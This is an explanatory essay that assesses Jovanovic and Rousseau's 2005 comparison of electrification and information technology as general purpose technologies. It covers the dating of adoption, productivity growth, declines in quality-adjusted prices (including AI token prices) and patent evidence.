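# Jovanovic and Rousseau's Comparison of Electrification and Information Technology

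## The 2005 chapter: its question, its dates and its growth forecast

Economists call an invention a general purpose technology when it spreads to most sectors, keeps improving and makes further invention easier. Steam power, electricity and information technology (IT) are the usual examples. In *General Purpose Technologies*, a 2005 chapter in the *Handbook of Economic Growth*, Boyan Jovanovic of New York University and Peter Rousseau of Vanderbilt University compared how the American economy took up electricity and IT. Their measures range from factory horsepower to the age of leading companies. They found that electricity spread faster and more evenly, while IT improved faster and came with more patents and trademarks.

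American output per hour had grown slowly for most of the period since the early 1970s, just when computers were entering offices and factories. The comparison was meant to help determine whether this slowdown was temporary. If IT was following the same course as electricity, growth would eventually speed up.

The chapter exists in three versions: a 2003 conference draft with the same title, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper issued in January 2005, and the Handbook version, also published in 2005. In the draft, Jovanovic and Rousseau wrote that "we are still waiting for computers to show up" in the productivity figures; in the working paper, they thought computers had finally appeared there. They also remarked in the draft that the differences between the two eras seemed to outnumber the similarities, whereas in the published abstract they emphasize the similarities. The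 draft and the working paper each list four similarities and five differences, and the lists are nearly identical. How alike the eras are is therefore a matter of judgment, and two more years of data led Jovanovic and Rousseau to judge them more alike.

### What counts as a general purpose technology

The definition comes from the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg. As Jovanovic and Rousseau use it, it has three parts:

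1. Pervasiveness: the technology spreads to most sectors.
2. Improvement: it gets better over time, and so keeps lowering its users' costs.
3. Innovation spawning: it makes it easier to invent and produce new products or processes.

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies*, began by observing that a few inventions perform a generic function that many products need. The steam engine and later the electric motor supplied continuous rotary motion, and microchips supply binary logic. Nobody could easily have foreseen that sewing, polishing and cutting would all run on rotary motion, or that controlling the fuel mixture in a car engine was a kind of computing. Users had to discover these applications. The third criterion concerns this research in the industries that use the technology, which becomes more productive as the technology itself improves.

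Their main example is the factory. A steam engine drove its machines through belts and shafts, so the machines had to stand where the shafts could reach them. Small electric motors let engineers put each machine where the work required it, and the gains from the new layouts far exceeded the energy savings.

Jovanovic and Rousseau concede that most technologies meet each of these criteria "to some degree", so a general purpose technology cannot differ in kind from any other. They add that innovation spawning is in a sense a form of pervasiveness, with invention counted as one more sector that the technology reaches. Because this definition sets no threshold, the list of general purpose technologies can grow too long, a problem David and Wright (2003) recognized in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*. Other scholars had by then added lasers, the internet, the factory system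 and mass production, and David and Wright doubted that history had been long enough for so many separate revolutions.

Defining general-purpose technologies by degree can still work if the degrees are measured, as the chapter sets out to do. But Jovanovic and Rousseau chose electricity and IT beforehand, looked only briefly at steam and the internal combustion engine, and did not apply the full set of measurements to any ordinary invention. Their method can therefore rank two technologies that everyone already accepts as general-purpose, but it is much less useful for deciding whether a new technology qualifies.

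### Dating the two eras

To compare the two technologies, Jovanovic and Rousseau needed a starting date for each, and they based it on adoption because choosing a famous event would be arbitrary. Electrification could be dated from 1879, when Thomas Edison invented his incandescent bulb, or from 1882, when the first large central power station opened at Pearl Street in New York. Information technology could be dated from 1952, when large mainframe computers predicted the winner of the presidential election.

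Jovanovic and Rousseau date the start of each era to the year the median sector reached one percent adoption. For electricity, they ranked 15 manufacturing sectors by horsepower share, the part of a sector's mechanical power that electric motors supplied. A straight line between the median sector's values for 1890 and 1900 reaches one percent in about 1894. For IT, they ranked 62 sectors by IT capital share, the part of the capital stock that consists of computer equipment and software. The median sector reached one percent in 1971.

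Jovanovic and Rousseau end a technology's era when its adoption curve flattens. Electricity adoption reached a plateau in about 1929, so they end its era in 1930. IT adoption was still rising when their data stopped in the early 2000s, so the IT era had not yet ended.

The starting dates coincide with two landmarks, the hydroelectric plant at Niagara Falls in 1894 and Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004, in 1971. Jovanovic and Rousseau do not claim that one percent is the right figure, only that it gives both technologies a common standard. But one percent marks a later stage of adoption for IT than for electricity. Electricity's share of manufacturing horsepower reached about 80 percent by the end of the 1920s, so one percent was the very start of its rise. IT's share is a fraction of everything that firms own, including buildings, and for the whole economy it was still below 10 percent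 in 2003, so at one percent it had already made some of its rise.

### Why the gains came late

Paul David, an economic historian, argued in 1991 that the computer's slow effect on productivity had a precedent in the dynamo, the machine that generates electric current. He and Gavin Wright returned to the dynamo's history with fuller data in their 2003 essay. In American manufacturing, total factor productivity, the ratio of output to the capital and labor used, grew by less than one percent a year for some three decades, then by more than five percent a year between 1919 and 1929.

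The productivity gains from electrification came late because factory owners had serviceable plants built around water or steam power, and scrapping them did not pay. Many began with group drive, in which an electric motor turned a shaft that served a cluster of machines, often by just adding a motor to the old equipment. Purchased power became much cheaper only after 1914 to 1917, as utilities built large central stations and connected their networks. In the 1920s, when the investment climate was good, firms built new plants with unit drive, a separate motor for each machine. The buildings could be single-story and lighter, materials moved through them faster, and a change in one department no longer stopped the whole works. Productivity growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause.

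David and Wright do not think electricity alone explains the 1920s, however. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and an hour of industrial labor cost 50 to 70 percent more after 1920 than a decade before, relative to the general price level. Employers hired more selectively and kept workers longer. On their account, the delay depended partly on wages, immigration law and the state of the investment market. None of these carries over to computers, which makes electrification harder to use as a timetable.

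The evidence in the 2005 chapter is a chart of annual growth in output per hour from 1874 to 2003, with a smoothed trend. As Jovanovic and Rousseau read it, growth was rapid around 1870, fell as electricity arrived in the 1890s and began to rise only after 1915. Growth was already declining when IT arrived in 1971 and did not recover until about 1997. They conclude that growth slowed at the start of both eras, and slowed more in the IT era.

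The evidence for the electrical half of that conclusion is weak. Jovanovic and Rousseau had only ten-year averages for the years before 1889 and filled the gaps by assuming steady growth, so the fast growth that makes the 1890s look slow is estimated from very few numbers. Later in the chapter they write that productivity was "high in the early years" of electrification and fell as the technology matured, which is hard to reconcile with a slowdown at the start. David and Wright's manufacturing figures support the delay better than the chapter's economy-wide series does.

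There is no such doubt about the IT slowdown. Productivity grew 2.8 percent a year from 1947 to 1973 and 1.2 percent a year from 1973 to 1979, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Average annual rate of change of productivity growth*. Jovanovic and Rousseau call the question of whether IT caused the slowdown far from settled. Several theoretical models predict that output will dip when a general purpose technology arrives, because workers have to learn it and firms have to reorganize around it. James Bessen concluded in 2002 that IT did cause a big part of the slowdown, and Diego Comin argued the opposite in a reply published alongside.

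Jovanovic and Rousseau's own dates support Comin's view to some extent. Productivity growth had been declining for more than a decade before 1971, and that year computers and software made up one percent of capital in the median sector. Some sectors were well above that, and six had passed five percent by 1975, so adoption costs may well have deepened the slump, but it is hard to see how they could have started it.

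The dating rule also affects how closely the two delays match. Sprague's 2021 analysis for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, *The U.S. productivity slowdown*, places the computer-age surge between 1997 and 2005. Counting from the chapter's starting dates, electricity took 25 years to produce a surge (1894 to 1919) and IT took 26 (1971 to 1997). Counting from Pearl Street and the election-night mainframe, the delays are 37 and 45 years. Both methods show a delay of several decades, but the near-exact match depends on the chapter's starting dates, so it would be unwise to base a forecast on it.

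### The forecast and the record so far

Jovanovic and Rousseau expected growth to be higher in the first half of the 21st century than in "say, the 1950s and 1960s", but they gave no figure. Electrification had brought turbulence and slow growth first and prosperity afterwards, and IT seemed to be on the same path. IT was also still spreading and getting cheaper, and it looked to them like the more revolutionary technology, so they thought its full effect had yet to come. Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, had argued in 2000 that IT did not measure up to electricity and would not have such good results.

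Labor productivity grew quickly in the 1950s and 1960s. Business-cycle figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics average about 2.7 percent a year from 1948 to 1969, ranging from 2.1 percent in the mid-1950s to 3.6 percent between 1948 and 1953. The table compares later growth with this postwar boom. Its row for 1973 to 1995 combines the bureau's averages for three shorter periods, weighted by their length. The row for 2005 to 2019 averages the yearly changes through 2018 in the bureau's *Figure 1. Labor productivity growth* and the 2019 figure from its *Nonfarm business sector labor productivity grew 1.9 percent in 2019*. The last row comes from the bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

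| Period | Growth in US output per hour, nonfarm business (percent a year) |
|---|---|
| 1947–1973 | 2.8 |
| 1973–1995 | about 1.4 |
| 1995–2000 | 2.5 |
| 2000–2005 | 3.0 |
| 2005–2019 | about 1.4 |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2 |

Jovanovic and Rousseau finished the chapter near the end of the strongest period of productivity growth in a generation. In 2006, the year after it was published, growth fell below its long-term average, and from 2010 to 2018 it was only 0.8 percent a year. Sprague estimates that the slowdown since 2005 reduced output by $10.9 trillion, and says economists still cannot fully explain it. These figures support Gordon's view much more than Jovanovic and Rousseau's for the period up to 2019.

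Gordon has since become less pessimistic. Gordon and Sayed (2024) find that output per hour in private business grew by only 1.1 percent a year from 2010 to 2019, the slowest decade on record, but they attribute much of the weakness to firms shedding workers in the recession and then rehiring them. Without that effect, they estimate growth of 1.9 percent, and they think the worry about long-term stagnation is overstated. Even 1.9 percent is well below the rate of the 1950s and 1960s, so the adjusted figure still does not support the forecast.

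Growth has since picked up, to 2.0 percent in 2023, 3.2 percent in 2024 and 2.3 percent in 2025. Output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier. Total factor productivity grew 1.0 percent a year from 2019 to 2025, up from 0.6 percent a year from 2007 to 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026). Fleming (2026), in *Q1 2026*, estimated the underlying trend in the spring at 2.5 percent, which would rival growth from 1997 to 2005 if it lasts, but not growth during the long postwar boom.

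Single quarters deserve little weight because their figures can change substantially on revision. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put annualized productivity growth in the third quarter at 3.6 percent, which resembles the boom Jovanovic and Rousseau had in mind, but it will revise that figure on December 8. It had already raised its second-quarter figure from 1.4 to 2.1 percent. *Productivity up 0.3 percent in first quarter 2026* (2026), released in June, lowered the first-quarter figure to 0.3 percent from the 0.8 percent announced in May.

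The forecast runs to 2050, so it cannot be proved wrong in 2026, but growth so far gives an idea of its prospects. Output per hour has grown by about 1.9 percent a year since 2000. For average growth from 2000 to 2050 to exceed that of the 1950s and 1960s, it would have to grow by roughly 3.5 to 3.8 percent a year from now until 2050. In the postwar figures, the United States has never sustained a rate close to that for 24 years. It averaged 3.6 percent between 1948 and 1953, but that period lasted less than five years.

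The comparison with electricity is a weak basis for predicting when an IT boom will come, because it can fit more than one date. A defender of Jovanovic and Rousseau could argue that electricity's best years also came late. Growth stayed low through the Depression and the 1940s, and the long boom began only around 1948, 54 years after the chapter's starting date for electricity. Counting 54 years from 1971, the starting date for IT, gives 2025. But this is only one precedent, and it had earlier seemed to place the IT boom in the late 1990s.

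Fast growth in the 2030s would not by itself settle the dispute with Gordon, because the two sides disagree about what IT can do as well as how fast output will rise. The chapter's measure of IT includes software, so spending on artificial intelligence would raise the IT capital share and count as a late stage of the era that began in 1971. Someone who regards artificial intelligence as a new general purpose technology would say instead that a new era had begun, and could accept that growth was fast but still think Gordon was right about computers.

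## How fast and how evenly electricity and IT spread

### Factory power and business capital

Jovanovic and Rousseau tracked electricity's spread using Richard DuBoff's 1964 estimates of the horsepower in American factories. The estimates cover power from water, steam, internal combustion engines and electric motors from 1869 to 1954, and from 1889 they give separate figures for 15 manufacturing sectors. The IT figures come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the federal agency that produces the national accounts, and cover the capital of 62 sectors from 1960 to 2001. IT capital means mainframes, personal computers (PCs), storage devices, printers, terminals and software, including programs that firms write for themselves.

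New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly, steepens and then levels off. The chapter's case that electricity spread faster depends largely on when each curve stopped getting steeper. Electricity reached this point by about 1905, 11 years after the chapter's starting date of 1894, and IT reached it in about 1997, 26 years after its starting date of 1971. Electricity continued to spread quickly until about 1919. Because IT's share was still climbing in 2003, Jovanovic and Rousseau expected the IT era to last longer than the 35 years of electrification.

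The 1905 date is approximate because Jovanovic and Rousseau drew straight lines between DuBoff's figures for 1899, 1904 and 1909. But an error of a few years would not eliminate the 15-year gap.

### Differences between sectors

Jovanovic and Rousseau examined how evenly each technology spread by ranking the sectors by their share at each date and plotting the 10th, 30th, 50th, 70th and 90th percentiles. With 15 manufacturing sectors, these are the 14th, 11th, 8th, 5th and 2nd largest shares. When the lines are close together, sectors had adopted the technology to a similar extent.

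Electricity reached every manufacturing sector within a few decades. Printing adopted it fastest at first. The gaps between sectors were widest around 1919, and then the slower adopters partly caught up. By 1929 electric motors supplied a little under 70 percent of horsepower in the median sector. IT spread less evenly. Some sectors adopted it very quickly, while others made little use of it until after 1985.

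Jovanovic and Rousseau also calculated rank correlations, which compare the order of the sectors at two dates. A correlation of 1 means the order did not change, and a correlation near 0 means the earlier order does not help predict the later one. For electricity, the correlation between 1899 and 1929 is 0.72, so the early leaders mostly stayed ahead. The correlation for steam between 1899 and 1939 is only 0.26, because some sectors abandoned it much faster than others.

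Overall, the ranking of sectors was about equally stable in both eras. Between one decade and the next, the rank correlations in Jovanovic and Rousseau's tables average 0.84 for electricity from 1889 to 1939 and 0.80 for IT from 1961 to 2001. Over two decades, they average 0.72 for electricity and 0.67 for IT. Jovanovic and Rousseau describe IT's correlations as "even higher" than electricity's, which is true only of some individual figures, such as the 0.91 between 1991 and 2001.

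Higher rank correlations for IT would not have meant that it spread more evenly. If the IT shares of three sectors rise from 1, 2 and 3 percent to 5, 10 and 20 percent, their order stays the same and the rank correlation is a perfect 1, but the gap between the highest and lowest grows from 2 points to 15. If three sectors instead all end up between 49 and 51 percent but change places along the way, adoption is almost perfectly even and the correlation is low. The percentiles are the right evidence on evenness, and they show that electricity spread more evenly than IT.

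The percentiles show electricity spreading more evenly than IT, but some of the difference may come from the narrower range of sectors used for electricity. The 15 electricity sectors are all in manufacturing, where nearly every business needed power to turn machines. The 62 IT sectors come from the whole private economy, and a farm and a bank have much less in common than a textile mill and a paper mill. Percentiles for IT in manufacturing alone would allow a fairer comparison, but Jovanovic and Rousseau do not report them.

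### Electric service and PCs in the home

In the home, however, Jovanovic and Rousseau found that the share of households with electric service rose after 1894 at about the same pace as the share that owned a PC rose after 1971. Nearly 70 percent of homes had electric service by 1929, but the figure then stalled for a few years before rising again.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, give dates for the same milestones that agree with these. They find that electric service reached roughly two-fifths of homes in about 1922, and PC ownership did so in about 1999. Counting from the chapter's starting dates, each took about 28 years.

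Having electric service is not quite equivalent to owning a PC, because electric service is a connection and a PC is an appliance. A home connected in 1910 could use electricity for lighting but had few affordable appliances to plug in. Measured by ownership of a major electrical appliance, electricity would probably appear to have spread more slowly than the PC.

### Why adoption took decades

In their 2003 draft, Jovanovic and Rousseau wrote that they did "not know" why electricity spread faster. In the 2005 version, they suggested some reasons but did not test them. Both technologies become more worthwhile as more people use them, since running cables to a neighborhood pays better with more customers and a computer is more useful once others are online. This shared effect does not explain why electricity spread faster. Electrical equipment may have been more profitable.

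They also suggest that falling prices made it sensible to wait. The price of a computer of constant performance fell by about 15 percent a year between 1971 and 1996, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Private fixed investment, chained price index*. A firm that put off a $100,000 purchase for a year could buy the same computing power for about $85,000. Buying immediately made sense only if a year's use was worth more than the $15,000 saved by waiting, plus interest.

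Physical obstacles slowed the spread of electricity. Wiring was expensive, rural homes were hard to reach, and power companies took decades to extend their networks. Factories converted in two stages, first to group drive and then to unit drive, which added to the delay. For PCs, Jovanovic and Rousseau think the main barrier in the home was the effort of learning to use one.

Jovanovic and Rousseau find it puzzling that PCs did not spread much faster than electric service. Computing power was getting cheaper far more quickly than electricity had, and affordable PCs appeared in the 1980s, some 15 years after their starting date for IT. Useful electrical appliances began to spread only after 1915, more than 20 years after their starting date for electricity. Buyers waiting for lower prices could explain part of the puzzle, but households had as much reason to wait as firms did, and they still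 adopted PCs as quickly as they had adopted electricity. The waiting explanation therefore works only if something else, such as the cost of wiring, slowed the spread of electricity in homes by a similar amount.

### Horsepower is not capital

The horsepower share and the IT capital share are fractions of different totals, and a hypothetical sector shows how much this matters. Power equipment (engines, motors and water wheels) makes up a tenth of the sector's capital, and a unit of horsepower costs the same from any source. When electric motors supply half of the horsepower, the sector is 50 percent electrified by the chapter's measure, but the motors are only 5 percent of its capital. At 80 percent of horsepower, the level of the late 1920s, they are 8 percent of its capital, which is close to IT's share in the early 2000s.

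Electricity's share of capital could never have come near 80 percent, because in 1929 all equipment made up only a quarter of American private business capital, $34 billion out of $137 billion, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets*. The rest was mostly buildings and other structures. Neither of the charts that Jovanovic and Rousseau compare shows electrical machinery's share of capital, so the charts cannot support their statement that IT seems to form a smaller part of the capital stock than electrical machinery did at the same stage.

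Jovanovic and Rousseau's finding about timing holds up better. If power equipment stays at a tenth of capital, electricity's share of capital is always a tenth of its share of horsepower, so the two curves stop accelerating in the same year. Measuring both technologies by their share of capital would even make electricity look faster. Under the same assumption, electric motors reach one percent of capital when they supply 10 percent of horsepower, which Esposito and Zhang date to about 1904 for manufacturing as a whole. Electricity would then have gone from one percent to its 1929 plateau in 25 years, whereas IT's share was still rising 32 years after it reached one percent.

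The share of workers who use computers is a better match for electricity's share of horsepower than IT's share of capital is, because a share of workers, like a share of horsepower, can reach 100 percent. Esposito and Zhang report that 25 percent of employed Americans used a computer at work in 1984, 37 percent in 1989, 46 percent in 1993 and 56 percent in 2003. By this measure IT was behind electricity at a similar age, but by much less than the capital figures suggest.

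The number of users also grew more slowly just as the IT capital share was rising fastest. Computer use at work rose by more than two percentage points a year between 1984 and 1993, but by only one point a year over the next decade. Much of the late rise in IT capital must therefore have come from people who already had computers using more equipment and software.

### Old computers at 1996 prices

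Jovanovic and Rousseau value all capital at 1996 prices. This is a routine correction for inflation for most assets, but it drastically reduces the value of older computers, because the price of a given amount of computer performance in 1996 was about one fifty-sixth of its 1971 level. A computer that cost $1 million in 1971 counts as about $18,000, while a building from the same year counts for more than it cost. Software is much less affected, since its price fell by only 17 percent over the same period, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis.

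Statisticians had already warned against similar calculations. *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data* (Whelan, 2000) gives three examples of misleading uses of the national accounts. One is a calculation that information-processing equipment had come to make up more than half of inflation-adjusted equipment investment. According to the official glossary, chained-dollar estimates should not be used to calculate shares, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis recommends in a presentation that shares be calculated at the prices of the time.

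Part of that warning concerns a method of adjusting for inflation in which the parts do not add up to the total. Jovanovic and Rousseau say their figures are in constant 1996 dollars, so they may have avoided this problem. But the choice of base year still matters. Whelan calculated that the American economy grew by 4.5 percent in 1998 if output is valued at 1995 prices, but by 37.4 percent at 1970 prices, because the older prices assign a very high value to each new computer.

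For the economy as a whole, using the prices of the day would move the start of the IT era at most four years earlier, to 1967. American businesses spent about $17 billion on computers from 1959 to 1971, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Private fixed investment*. At the end of 1971 they owned $4.6 billion of software, according to the Federal Reserve Board's *Private Domestic Sectors; Nonresidential Software, Current Cost Basis, Level*, and their capital of all kinds was worth $1,275 billion. Even if no computer had ever worn out or lost value, IT would have been at most 1.7 percent of business capital at the prices of the time, and it could not have passed one percent before 1967.

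At 1996 prices, IT was at most about 0.3 percent of business capital in 1971. This is hard to reconcile with the chapter's finding that IT had already reached one percent of capital in the median sector that year. A threefold gap is surprising, even though the median sector's share can exceed the share for the whole economy because some industries own a lot of capital and few computers. The 1971 date needs checking against the original data.

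Valuing computers at 1996 prices also makes the later rise look steeper, but IT adoption really was still accelerating in the late 1990s, long after the corresponding stage for electricity. Software is a good test because its price changed so little. Measured at each year's prices, its share of business capital rose from 0.4 percent in 1971 to 1.5 percent in 1996 and 2.3 percent in 2000, with the largest annual gain in 1999.

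### Other starting dates

Either technology can appear to have spread faster, depending on the starting date. The table counts the years from each starting date to two milestones. Business adoption stopped accelerating in 1905 for electricity and 1997 for IT, and about two-fifths of homes had electric service in 1922 and a PC in 1999.

| Starting date | Years until business adoption stopped accelerating | Years until about two-fifths of homes |
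|---|---|---|
| Electricity, 1882 (Pearl Street power station) | 23 | 40 |
| Electricity, 1894 (the chapter's date) | 11 | 28 |
| IT, 1971 (the chapter's date) | 26 | 28 |
| IT, 1977 (first mass-market PCs) | 20 | 22 |
| IT, 1981 (IBM PC) | 16 | 18 |

If electrification is dated from 1894, businesses adopted electricity faster than IT, whether IT is dated from 1971, 1977 or 1981. If electrification is dated from 1882, electricity leads by only three years when IT is dated from 1971, and IT spread faster when it is dated from 1977 or 1981. Households adopted the PC at least as fast as electric service on all of these dates.

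The fairest comparison starts from similar events for both technologies. Esposito and Zhang treat Pearl Street and the microprocessor as technical breakthroughs. Counting from those, business adoption took 23 years for electricity and 26 for IT. They treat the 1896 power line from Niagara and the PCs of 1977 as the first usable products, and from those it took 9 years and 20. Electricity was faster by 3 years on the first count and 11 on the second. Dating IT from the PC also makes its adoption look faster than it was, because firms had already been using mainframes for years. Firms spent $5.7 billion on computers in 1977 alone, and very little of that can have gone on PCs, which had only just reached the market.

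### IT since 2003

The table extends the chapter's record past 2003 by dividing software and computer spending by private nonresidential capital from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, all at each year's prices. The computer column shows annual purchases rather than all the computers in use, but computers wear out quickly, so a long fall in purchases relative to capital means that computers' share of capital is falling too.

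| Year | Software as a share of business capital (percent) | Computer purchases that year, relative to business capital (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 0.4 | 0.22 |
| 1985 | 0.8 | 0.63 |
| 1996 | 1.5 | 0.80 |
| 2000 | 2.3 | 0.89 |
| 2003 | 2.2 | 0.61 |
| 2010 | 2.3 | 0.53 |
| 2017 | 2.8 | 0.44 |
| 2024 | 3.4 | 0.50 |

By these figures, the spread of IT had already leveled off when the chapter came out, but this looks more like a pause than the end of the IT era. Software's share hardly changed between 2000 and 2010, while computer purchases fell relative to capital. Software began to gain again after 2010, and by 2024 its share was 50% larger than in 2000. Strictly applied, the chapter's rule for ending an era would still end the IT era in about 2000, after 29 years. That would make it shorter than the electrification era, whereas Jovanovic and Rousseau expected it to be longer.

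The pause might disappear if computer spending were valued at 1996 prices. Actual spending on computers rose only from $80 billion in 2003 to $106 billion in 2017. At 1996 prices, the same purchases rose from about $320 billion to $860 billion, because each dollar came to buy much more computing power. The chapter's measure would therefore probably have kept rising while firms spent a shrinking share of their budgets on computers.

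Home PC ownership has leveled off more clearly. It rose from 8 percent of households in 1984 to 79 percent in 2015, according to the Census Bureau's *Computer and Internet Use in the United States* (2018). A separate Census Bureau survey found a desktop or laptop in 78 percent of homes in 2015, and Ryan, who wrote the 2018 report, gives 77 percent for 2016. In the report's 2021 edition, the share of homes with some type of computer is 95 percent, but that figure includes smartphones and tablets, which the chapter's PC series does not.

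Business spending on computers rose from $179 billion in 2024 to $271 billion in 2025. Much of the increase went into data centers for artificial intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) cites company reports that Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon planned to spend most or nearly all of their 2025 investment on these data centers and their equipment.

A boom of this kind can raise IT's share of the nation's capital without changing its share in the median sector. The national accounts generally credit a computer to the company that owns it, so computing power that a manufacturer rents from Amazon doesn't count toward manufacturing's IT capital. In 1971 a firm's own machines were a reasonable guide to how much computing it did, but as firms rent more, the chapter's measure will increasingly understate how widely IT has spread.

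## Price declines, patents and new firms

### Electricity and computer prices

IT spread more slowly than electricity but improved much faster. Jovanovic and Rousseau measured improvement by how far quality-adjusted prices fell relative to consumer prices. The price of electricity fell about tenfold between 1903 and 2000, while the quality-adjusted price of computers fell about 10,000-fold between 1960 and 1999.

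These falls took very different lengths of time, so yearly rates allow a better comparison. Electricity prices fell tenfold over 97 years, or about 2.3 percent a year, which halves the price every 29 years. Computer prices fell 10,000-fold over 39 years, or about 21 percent a year, which halves the price every three years. Computer prices therefore fell about ten times as fast.

Jovanovic and Rousseau write that the price of IT fell "100 times faster, at least". They show no calculation for this, and the phrase already appears in their 2003 draft. Their figures do not produce this ratio. The total fall was 1,000 times as large for computers as for electricity, and the yearly rate was about ten times as high. A price falling 100 times as fast as electricity's would drop by about 91 percent every year.

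The century-long average may understate how fast electricity prices fell during electrification, since most of those 97 years came after that era. But even if the whole tenfold fall had happened by 1930, electricity prices would have fallen about 8 percent a year, and computer prices fell almost three times as fast.

Jovanovic and Rousseau acknowledge a bigger problem with the price of a kilowatt-hour, which leaves out improvements in motors and other electrical equipment. They used this price because they had no price index for electrical machinery covering the first half of the 20th century. As a result, they compare the cost of running electrical equipment with the cost of buying computers. More efficient motors could not have closed the gap, because even a motor that wasted half its current could at most double its output per kilowatt-hour. Cheaper and more useful equipment would narrow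 the gap further, but to match computers, the cost of electric light and motion would have had to fall by 19 percent a year on top of the fall in the price of power.

The computer index joins a series for 1960 to 1978 that includes mainframes to one for 1979 to 1999 that covers only PCs. Jovanovic and Rousseau concede that the two are not directly comparable. The mismatch has little effect on the yearly rate of decline. If the join made the total fall look twice as large as it was, the true rate would be 19.6 percent instead of 21.

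Jovanovic and Rousseau's comparison of electricity prices with equipment prices in general is much less useful. They report that the two fell at about the same pace until 1960, but they had no quality-adjusted equipment index for the years before 1947 and used the price of electricity in its place for 1902 to 1946. For most of the period, they were comparing electricity prices with themselves. Car prices offer an independent comparison, and they also fell about tenfold over the century. On price alone, electricity was no more remarkable than the car, and Jovanovic and Rousseau accept that both might qualify as general purpose technologies.

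### The price of AI

AI seems to be getting cheaper even faster than computers did. Providers usually charge by the token, a short fragment of text. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) estimated how the price per token varies with a model's ability, measured by public test scores. For a constant level of ability, the price fell by about 40 percent a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 10 to 59 percent.

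All of this decline came from better models. The average list price of the models on sale rose slightly, but new models were more capable at similar prices. Half of the decline came in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The index did not fall from January to July 2026.

Researchers who track the lowest cost of reaching a fixed test score find much steeper declines. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated each model's cost on a test by multiplying the tokens it used by the price per token. Among the models that offered the best value, the cost of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. In September 2026, Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI development, estimated the yearly fall at 13-fold. Its earlier estimates had ranged from 9-fold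 to 900-fold, depending on the test and the score.

| Price | Period | Fall per year (percent) | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, per kilowatt-hour | 1903–2000 | 2.3 | 29 years |
| Computers, quality-adjusted | 1960–1999 | 21 | 3 years |
| AI, quality-adjusted, all models | January 2025–July 2026 | 40 | 16 months |
| AI, cost of a fixed test score | April 2024–November 2025 | 80–90 | 4–5 months |

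Zhu's index is the closest match to the chapter's computer index because it covers the whole range of models on sale, not just the cheapest at each level. An earlier OECD index, which Zhu cites, fell by about 80 percent between March 2023 and January 2025, or about 58 percent a year. Both rates are well above the 21 percent a year for computers.

But 21 percent lies within Zhu's confidence interval. Zhu repeated the calculation with two other ways of handling errors in the ability scores, and both intervals lie entirely above 21 percent. However, six of the ten tests that anchor the ability scale showed a pattern consistent with questions leaking into training data. Without those six, the ranking of models hardly changes, but the estimated declines are smaller and all three intervals include 21 percent. AI is probably getting cheaper faster than computers did, but 18 months of data cannot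 show that it will do so for 39 years.

The price of power understates electricity's progress because better motors did more work with each kilowatt-hour. Newer AI models, however, often use more tokens to answer a question, so the price per token can overstate AI's progress. Zhu could not establish that the quality-adjusted price of a completed task had fallen, although that part of the data covers few models and relies on token counts from a single point in time.

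Gundlach and colleagues allowed for the extra tokens and still found that the price of reaching a fixed score fell steeply. They also found that the cost of running the most capable models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because these models were bigger and did more reasoning. Users can therefore get last year's performance for far less, but may pay more if they always want the best model.

### Patents and trademarks

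To measure innovation spawning, their third criterion, Jovanovic and Rousseau counted the patents issued and trademarks registered per million Americans. Patenting surged between 1900 and 1930 and again after 1977, and trademarks followed a similar pattern. They rank IT above electricity on this criterion because the second surge was stronger. They point to the computer's role in simulation and in designing new drugs.

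The surges in patenting coincide with the two eras, but Jovanovic and Rousseau did not separate electrical or computing patents from the rest, so the totals show only that inventors were active while each technology was spreading. The second surge could also have a legal cause. In 1982 Congress created a court to hear patent appeals, and it gained a reputation for favoring patent holders.

Kortum and Lerner, in *Stronger Protection or Technological Revolution*, tested this explanation and rejected it. If the court had made American patents more valuable, inventors everywhere should have sought more of them. But according to the NBER's 1998 summary of their work, the biggest increase was in applications by American inventors, who filed more at home and abroad. The share of new and small applicants also rose, so large companies with established patent departments did not cause the surge either.

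Jovanovic and Rousseau cite Kortum and Lerner's work as evidence that technology caused the surge in patenting, which simplifies what Kortum and Lerner concluded. They mainly credited better management of research, including a shift toward applied work, and thought IT had helped by making research faster. Patent applications rose across a broad range of industries, with no special concentration in software. This would happen if computers made all research more productive, but also if research were better managed. The evidence against the legal explanation is therefore stronger than the evidence that IT was responsible.

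The second surge also looks smaller when the count covers only American inventors. They filed between 40,000 and 80,000 applications a year from 1900 to 1980 and about 120,000 a year by 1995, but the US population more than tripled between 1900 and 1995. Even at 40,000 applications, the rate in 1900 would have been more than 500 per million people, compared with about 460 in 1995. The chapter's totals include patents issued to foreign inventors, so they are a poor measure of how inventive Americans had become.

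Trademarks provide a partial check on the patent evidence because patent law does not affect them. Their rise supports the view that more new products were reaching the market, but companies also register trademarks for products that closely resemble existing ones. Jovanovic and Rousseau mention a study of bananas in which brand names reflected real differences in quality. They accept that the link between brand names and quality may vary from one market to another.

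The third criterion concerns whether one invention led to others in different fields, which patent totals cannot measure. Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas tested this in *Was Electricity a General Purpose Technology?* (2004), using citations to patents that belonged to publicly traded companies in the 1920s. They rejected the hypothesis that electricity was a general purpose technology.

This result is awkward because electricity is a standard example of a general-purpose technology. The sample comes from the last decade of the electrification era, long after the basic inventions. Patents may also miss much of what electricity made possible. For example, rearranging factory machines to take advantage of separate motors was a valuable innovation, but firms often could not patent it. Patent citations are probably a poor test of this criterion, and if so, the chapter's use of patents to rank IT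 above electricity is also less convincing.

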